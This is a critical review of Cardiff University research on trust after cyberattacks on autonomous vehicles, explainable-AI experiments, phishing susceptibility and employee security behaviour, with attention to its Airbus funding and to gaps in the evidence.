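In November 2025, the Australian university UNSW published *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, an article announcing a talk by Morgan. According to the article, research in the UK and Japan and emerging evidence from Australia showed that, after a hack, most people tested "would never get in one again". The only study it cites is the one by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, which was then under review.

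The published results do not support this. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they were to use any self-driving car, from 0 ("Would not use") to 100 ("Would use all the time"). The average fell slightly, from 50 to 43. With an average of 43 and a standard deviation of 32.5, at most 37% of participants can have chosen zero. Average trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 37 to 41.

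A majority could have chosen zero in only one group, the 27 people who had read about a high readiness rating and a bad response, whose willingness averaged 26. For the second experiment, the paper compares willingness after good and bad responses, which does not show how many people would refuse to ride. The Australian evidence may be different, but the article gives no figures for it. Quoted directly in the article, Morgan says more cautiously that after a real attack "a lot of people" would probably never get in one again.

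The rise in general trust is surprising because general trust fell after the crash in the assistant experiments. Perhaps participants were reassured because the hacked car kept driving safely. An attack that injured somebody could damage trust much more.

### Attacks in driving simulators

Simulator studies by other teams also found that attacks reduce trust, and some recorded what people did as well as what they said. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) at Coventry University put 38 people in a simulated self-driving car that could need them to take over. Every participant experienced a ransomware message on the screen and a silent fault in which the turn signals stopped appearing on the displays. Trust fell after these failures, especially after the ransomware, and some scores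 were so low that the team thought people had come to distrust automated driving.

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) describes how drivers behaved in an experiment with the same two failures and the same number of participants. Drivers took over more often after the ransomware than after the silent fault. Once they had taken over, they steered less well than the automation had, although their speed was smoother. Losing trust in a car can therefore itself reduce safety if the automation is still working.

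In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Bryans and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people simulated robotaxi rides along a five-mile urban route. Each person experienced a normal ride, a passive attack and an active attack. The passive attack reduced trust and made people more uncertain. Passengers reacted more strongly to the active attack, feeling less safe and seeing more risk. These studies support the Cardiff finding that trust falls after an attack, and suggest that the size of the fall depends on what passengers notice.

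### What repairs trust

The best evidence that trust can recover fully comes from a study of an ordinary fault. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers completed three simulated journeys in a car with conditional automation, which failed during the last one. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered completely over time.

Trust seems to be harder to restore after a cyber attack. In a simulator study by Lim and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2024), trust recovered only partly even when the car went back to driving without errors, and news of a security fix did not restore it either. People may see an attack differently from a fault because an attacker can come back, but the two studies differed in too many ways to establish this. Likewise, participants in the survey by Mei and colleagues still trusted an AI driver less after hearing that a failure had been corrected.

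In the Cardiff experiments, participants who read about a good company response trusted the company more than those who read about a bad one. No group read a neutral statement or nothing at all, so the experiments do not show that a good response repairs trust. The bad response may instead have reduced trust further. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe the benefit as a smaller reduction in trust, which fits the evidence better than repair does. The good response combined a working plan, prompt disclosure and compensation, so the results do not identify which of these mattered.

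Restoring trust to its original level is not always desirable. A company with no plan for an attack has given people a good reason to trust it less, and an apology or compensation would not make its cars more secure. If the company fixes the weakness and people still distrust its cars, they may distrust them more than they should, but judging that requires evidence that the fix works.

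## Explanations of AI and staff cyber security: the work with Airbus

The Cardiff team has also studied trust in the workplace, with support from Airbus. One experiment tested how explanations of an AI system affect people's decisions and their trust in it. The rest of the work is about employees and cyber security, where the danger is often that someone trusts a message they shouldn't.

### The partnership and its funding

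While on secondment to Airbus, Morgan helped set up a cyber psychology team there in March 2019. The Human-Centric Cyber Security Accelerator followed in February 2020. "Human-centric" means designing security around how people think and work, instead of blaming them for mistakes. Cardiff University's *Cardiff academic examines ‘human-centric’ cyber security* (2020) describes the accelerator as a research programme within Airbus in Newport, with Morgan as technical lead. In October 2022, the partners launched the Airbus Centre of Excellence in Human Centric Cyber Security at the university, which Morgan also leads.

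Cardiff has an older Airbus centre for cyber security analytics, which opened in 2017 under the computer scientist Pete Burnap. Its work includes using machine learning to detect attacks, but it did not produce the studies described here.

Airbus paid for Morgan's post, a research associate and two PhD students. Further money came from Endeavr, which Cardiff University's *Celebrating the Airbus Centre of Excellence* (2022) describes as a joint venture between Airbus and the Welsh Government. Airbus also funded the experiment on explanations, and four of the paper's nine authors worked for the company.

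The papers disclose this support, and nothing in them suggests that Airbus influenced the results. Airbus may have influenced the questions, since the security studies examine what employees think and do more than the quality of their employers' systems. The publicity needs more caution than the papers. In Cardiff University's *Celebrating Excellence in Human Centric Cybersecurity* (2022), Morgan says the team has a tool that "can predict 65 per cent of the reasons" why staff take cyber risks. The figures published in 2025 were 55% and 60%, which measure how well one set of questionnaire answers predicted another.

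### Sorting wine with a decision tree

Explainable AI is a group of methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output. One method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the AI and show people how the simpler model works. The simpler model's fidelity is the proportion of its predictions that match the AI's. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) used decision trees as the simpler models. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of branching choices, and a tree with more levels describes the AI's behaviour in more detail.

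The team told 57 psychology undergraduates that an AI had learned to identify the region a wine came from and was now nearly perfect. The students then tried the same task, choosing between two regions using seven measurements for each wine, such as alcohol and colour intensity. Three groups had a decision tree on the screen, with one, two or three levels, and a control group had no tree. Everyone sorted 60 wines with feedback after each answer and then 60 without feedback. The groups with trees finished with a round that had neither tree nor feedback.

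Students who had a tree made much more accurate decisions than the control group (η² = 0.59), but the number of levels made almost no difference to accuracy. Students with three levels took roughly three times as long over each wine as students with one level. They also trusted the AI more (p = .020, η² = 0.17) and felt that they understood it better.

The extra levels changed how students felt about the AI without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues put this down to a ceiling effect, meaning that accuracy was already too high to improve much. They note the same problem in a US defence research programme on explainable AI with about 12,700 participants, where most users liked the explanations but many of the tasks were too easy for an explanation to improve performance. The team also suggests that students who worked through a complicated tree may have rated the AI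 as trustworthy to justify the effort.

Two of the paper's other conclusions have weaker support. The team suggests that a very simple explanation can be worse than none, because trust was generally higher in the control group than among students with one or two levels. But the reported statistics imply that the control group had only 13 members, and the paper gives no significance test for this comparison. The team also concludes that the trees still helped after they were removed, but accuracy fell significantly in the final round. The control group did not take part in that round, so the study has no comparison with students who had practised as much without a tree.

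### How to test for over-trust in AI advice

The students never received the AI's advice on a particular wine, so they had no chance to follow or reject bad advice. The experiment shows that people can learn a task from an explanation, but it does not show whether explanations make them rely on AI too much. Zhang and colleagues recognise this gap, writing that explanations should also "indicate when trust might not be appropriate".

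A small change to the task would test this. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) discusses a two-step procedure in which people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the AI were wrong about a fifth of the wines, researchers could count how often students gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice, which would indicate over-trust, and how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, which would indicate under-trust. A good explanation would reduce both. An explanation that only made students follow the AI more often, whether or not the AI was right, would increase over-trust.

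Trust ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of test. The same paper cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people's ratings did not predict their performance on decision-making tasks. Results from proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for real decisions, did not predict results on the real decisions either. The wine experiment used a proxy task, and all its evidence about trust came from ratings.

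More recent evidence suggests that the risk is real. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study in which people screened entries to a social-impact competition. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. When the recommendations came with written explanations, people followed them more often but did not make better decisions, and they were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. A decision tree may work differently, because people can check a wine against it step by step.

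### Phishing as misplaced trust

A phishing email is a fraudulent message that tries to get the reader to click a link, open an attachment or hand over information. Phishing exploits over-trust, because anyone who falls for it has relied on an untrustworthy sender they could not check. Staff cannot solve this by trusting nobody, because they have to answer genuine invoices and requests.

In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023) examined how the subject of an email changes the effect of persuasion techniques. They recruited a representative UK sample of 300 people and had complete data from 271. Participants imagined that they were Christie, an employee of a technology supplier, and decided whether to respond to each of 30 emails, which covered five subjects in six versions each. Some versions appealed to the sender's authority, some set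 a deadline (time urgency), some mentioned a limited supply (scarcity), and some combined a deadline with one of the other techniques. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose to respond.

| Technique | Conference invitation | Invoice | Loss of account access | Personal finance | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 83.0 | 36.9 | 51.3 | 46.9 |
| Time urgency | 38.0 | 87.5 | 41.0 | 77.5 | 25.1 |
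| Authority | 69.7 | 84.9 | 43.2 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Scarcity | 35.8 | 70.5 | 46.5 | 76.4 | 21.4 |
| Authority and urgency | 46.1 | 85.6 | 48.7 | 72.3 | 40.5 |
| Scarcity and urgency | 41.7 | 81.5 | 37.5 | 57.9 | 13.3 |

The effect of persuasion techniques depended on what the email was about, although the team had expected them to increase responses generally. Authority nearly tripled responses to the conference invitation. No technique significantly changed responses to the email about losing account access, and a deadline or limited supply reduced responses to the survey. Most participants answered the invoice however it was written. Combining two techniques generally worked no better than using the stronger one alone.

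These percentages do not measure how often people fall for phishing. The emails had no visible sender addresses or working links, so nothing showed whether they were genuine, and responding to an invoice may be what Christie's employer would want. Raywood-Burke and colleagues accept that the text of an email is a poor guide to whether it is fraudulent. They sensibly recommend that training focus less on wording and more on clues that predict fraud better, though the experiment did not test this advice.

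The design and analysis also have weaknesses. Each combination of subject and technique appeared in only one email, so some differences may come from that email's wording. The statistical tests treated the answers as if they came from different people, although every participant judged all 30 emails. The results for the largest differences would probably hold under a more suitable test, but those for some of the smaller ones might change.

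Field studies support parts of the result. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees and found that signs of authority made people more likely to click. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, found that insecure behaviour was associated with requests that matched what people were expecting, and with feeling under time pressure when answering emails. The link with expected requests may help explain the Cardiff result for invoices, since checking invoices is an ordinary part of office work.

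### Interruptions and slips

People can also leak information without trusting the wrong person. Somebody who is interrupted while checking an email may skip a step they know well, which psychologists call an action slip. The Cardiff team built a task named SECURITY to study these slips. Participants make eight checks on an email that may contain sensitive information, with the task's name as a reminder of the steps.

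According to Cardiff University, participants made fewer errors on this task than on similar tasks with less meaningful content, but they took longer to resume after more complex interruptions. In a related project, researchers showed people which part of a task they had been looking at before an interruption, or marked the order of their earlier actions. These aids may have improved accuracy but did not help people resume faster, because people needed time to interpret them. The university's summaries give no sample sizes or effect sizes, so these results are tentative. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funded a project on task switching among security professionals, but the project's summary lists research questions and no findings.

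Slips like these need a different remedy from phishing. Teaching staff to be more suspicious would not stop them forgetting a step, but software that tracks their place in a task might.

### Predicting which employees take risks

Another part of the research looks for differences between people. In *Human individual difference predictors in cyber-security*, Raywood-Burke, Bishop and colleagues (2021) tried to model secure behaviour using a visual analogue scale, which lets people mark any point along a line instead of choosing from a few fixed answers. This gives finer data but cannot correct for people who misjudge or misreport their own behaviour.

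*The Employee Cybersecurity Awareness Framework* (Bishop, Asquith and Morgan, 2025) reports the team's largest project in this area, which included three questionnaire studies of working people in the UK. The first had 70 participants, recruited through Cardiff University and an online panel. The second had 156 employees of one multinational company, and the third had 326 employees of various organisations.

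In the first study, people who reported secure behaviour also tended to be confident in their security skills (r = 0.66), have experience of security matters (0.64) and keep up to date with threats (0.63). Personality was less strongly related to behaviour. Conscientious people tended to report safer behaviour (0.34) and impulsive people riskier behaviour (−0.30), but neither relationship was significant in the second study. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists both as confirmed by the second study. These results give employers little reason to screen staff by personality.

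The team then looked for questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. It found a group of 25, which it called "cybersecurity awareness". They cover six things:

- how likely and how serious employees think an attack would be
- confidence in their own security skills
- how well they keep up with current threats
- their attitude to careful behaviour
- their view of company security policy
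- their experience of security and involvement in it

Awareness explained 55% of the variation in self-reported behaviour in the second study and 60% in the third. These are high figures for psychology, but the two measures overlap. The team measured awareness partly by asking whether careful security behaviour is useful, and behaviour partly by asking whether people consider experts' recommendations, and anyone who likes to appear careful will agree with both. The median participant in each study rated their own behaviour 6 out of 7. Before the second study, the team dropped its questions on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

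None of the three studies checked whether people with high awareness clicked on fewer phishing links or caused fewer breaches. Bishop and colleagues recommend adding objective tests. Until these are added, employers can use the questionnaire to find out what staff think about security but should not use it to decide who is a risk.

### Are people the weakest link?

In 2020, Morgan said the team wanted to challenge the industry's belief that "people are always the weakest link". At the 2022 launch, Morgan went further, saying that people could be the strongest link. The older view persists in the partnership. In Cardiff University's *Partnership forges excellence in Human Centric Cyber Security* (2022), the vice-chancellor says that human actions are often the weakest link, and Bishop and colleagues call users "the weakest link" in the first sentence of their 2025 paper.

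That paper cites industry figures linking 82% of reported incidents in 2021 and 76% in 2024 to people. These figures cannot settle the argument because they leave out attacks that employees noticed and stopped. Phishing emails also reach employees only when technical filters miss them, so an employee's mistake often follows a technical failure.

Those who call people the weakest link may also be judging them by results, as participants did in the experiments on car crashes. Raywood-Burke (2023) argues in *Cognitive Load and Subjective Time Pressure* that the quality of a decision also depends on the information available and how likely each outcome was. By that standard, an employee who answers a convincing fake invoice may have made a reasonable decision.

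The Cardiff research supports a modest version of the group's claim, that employers can change some of the conditions in which mistakes happen. Responses to emails varied greatly with the emails' content, and interruptions affected how people carried out security checks. But the research does not show that people can be the strongest link, because none of these studies counted the attacks that staff caught and software missed. A convincing test would count those attacks in a real company before and after a change in training or design, and compare the results with those of similar staff who did not receive the change.

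Morgan said in 2022 that the team would concentrate on interventions, though some earlier work had already done so. Cardiff University's *Browse by Current Cardiff authors* page lists a 2019 paper on training people to recognise fraudulent pop-ups and a 2022 paper on prompting safer choices for smart devices at home. The 2025 framework recommends involving staff in writing security policy and giving them feedback when they report phishing, but does not test either idea. Reporting deserves more attention, because the people who fell for the phishing email in Distler's study told nobody.

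### Human-machine teaming

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems share a task and rely on each other's part in it. The centre has published few experimental results on this. Morgan's publications include reviews, such as Yang, Liu and Morgan (2024) on human-centred manufacturing, and technical work on detecting workers' fatigue. An experiment on handing control between a driver and a simulated autonomous car dates from 2017, before the centre opened. In most of the later car experiments, the person is a passenger with nothing to do. The wine experiment is closer to teaming, but its participants learned the AI's task instead of sharing it.

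The largest current project is the AI for Collective Intelligence hub, which the University of Bristol leads. Gregory (2024), in *Cardiff lends expertise to UK-wide AI research initiative*, describes it as one of nine AI hubs that share £80 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The hub has about £12 million over five years and plans to collect data from large groups of people, find patterns with machine learning, and use "smart agents" (software that gives people information or guidance) to influence what they do next. Proposed areas of use include healthcare, pandemics, city planning and financial stability.

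Morgan leads the human-centred design theme with Laura Smith of the University of Bath. The slides for Morgan's talk *How to Build Trust in AI* describe the theme's plans for workshops with users, prototypes, a toolkit for measuring trust and research on how trust changes across large groups, but contain no results. Morgan's publications include two hub papers: a national research strategy from 2024 and a 2025 article on the potential and challenges of the field.

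The plans also include calibrating trust, so the hub will need to measure how good the agents' advice is as well as how much people trust it.
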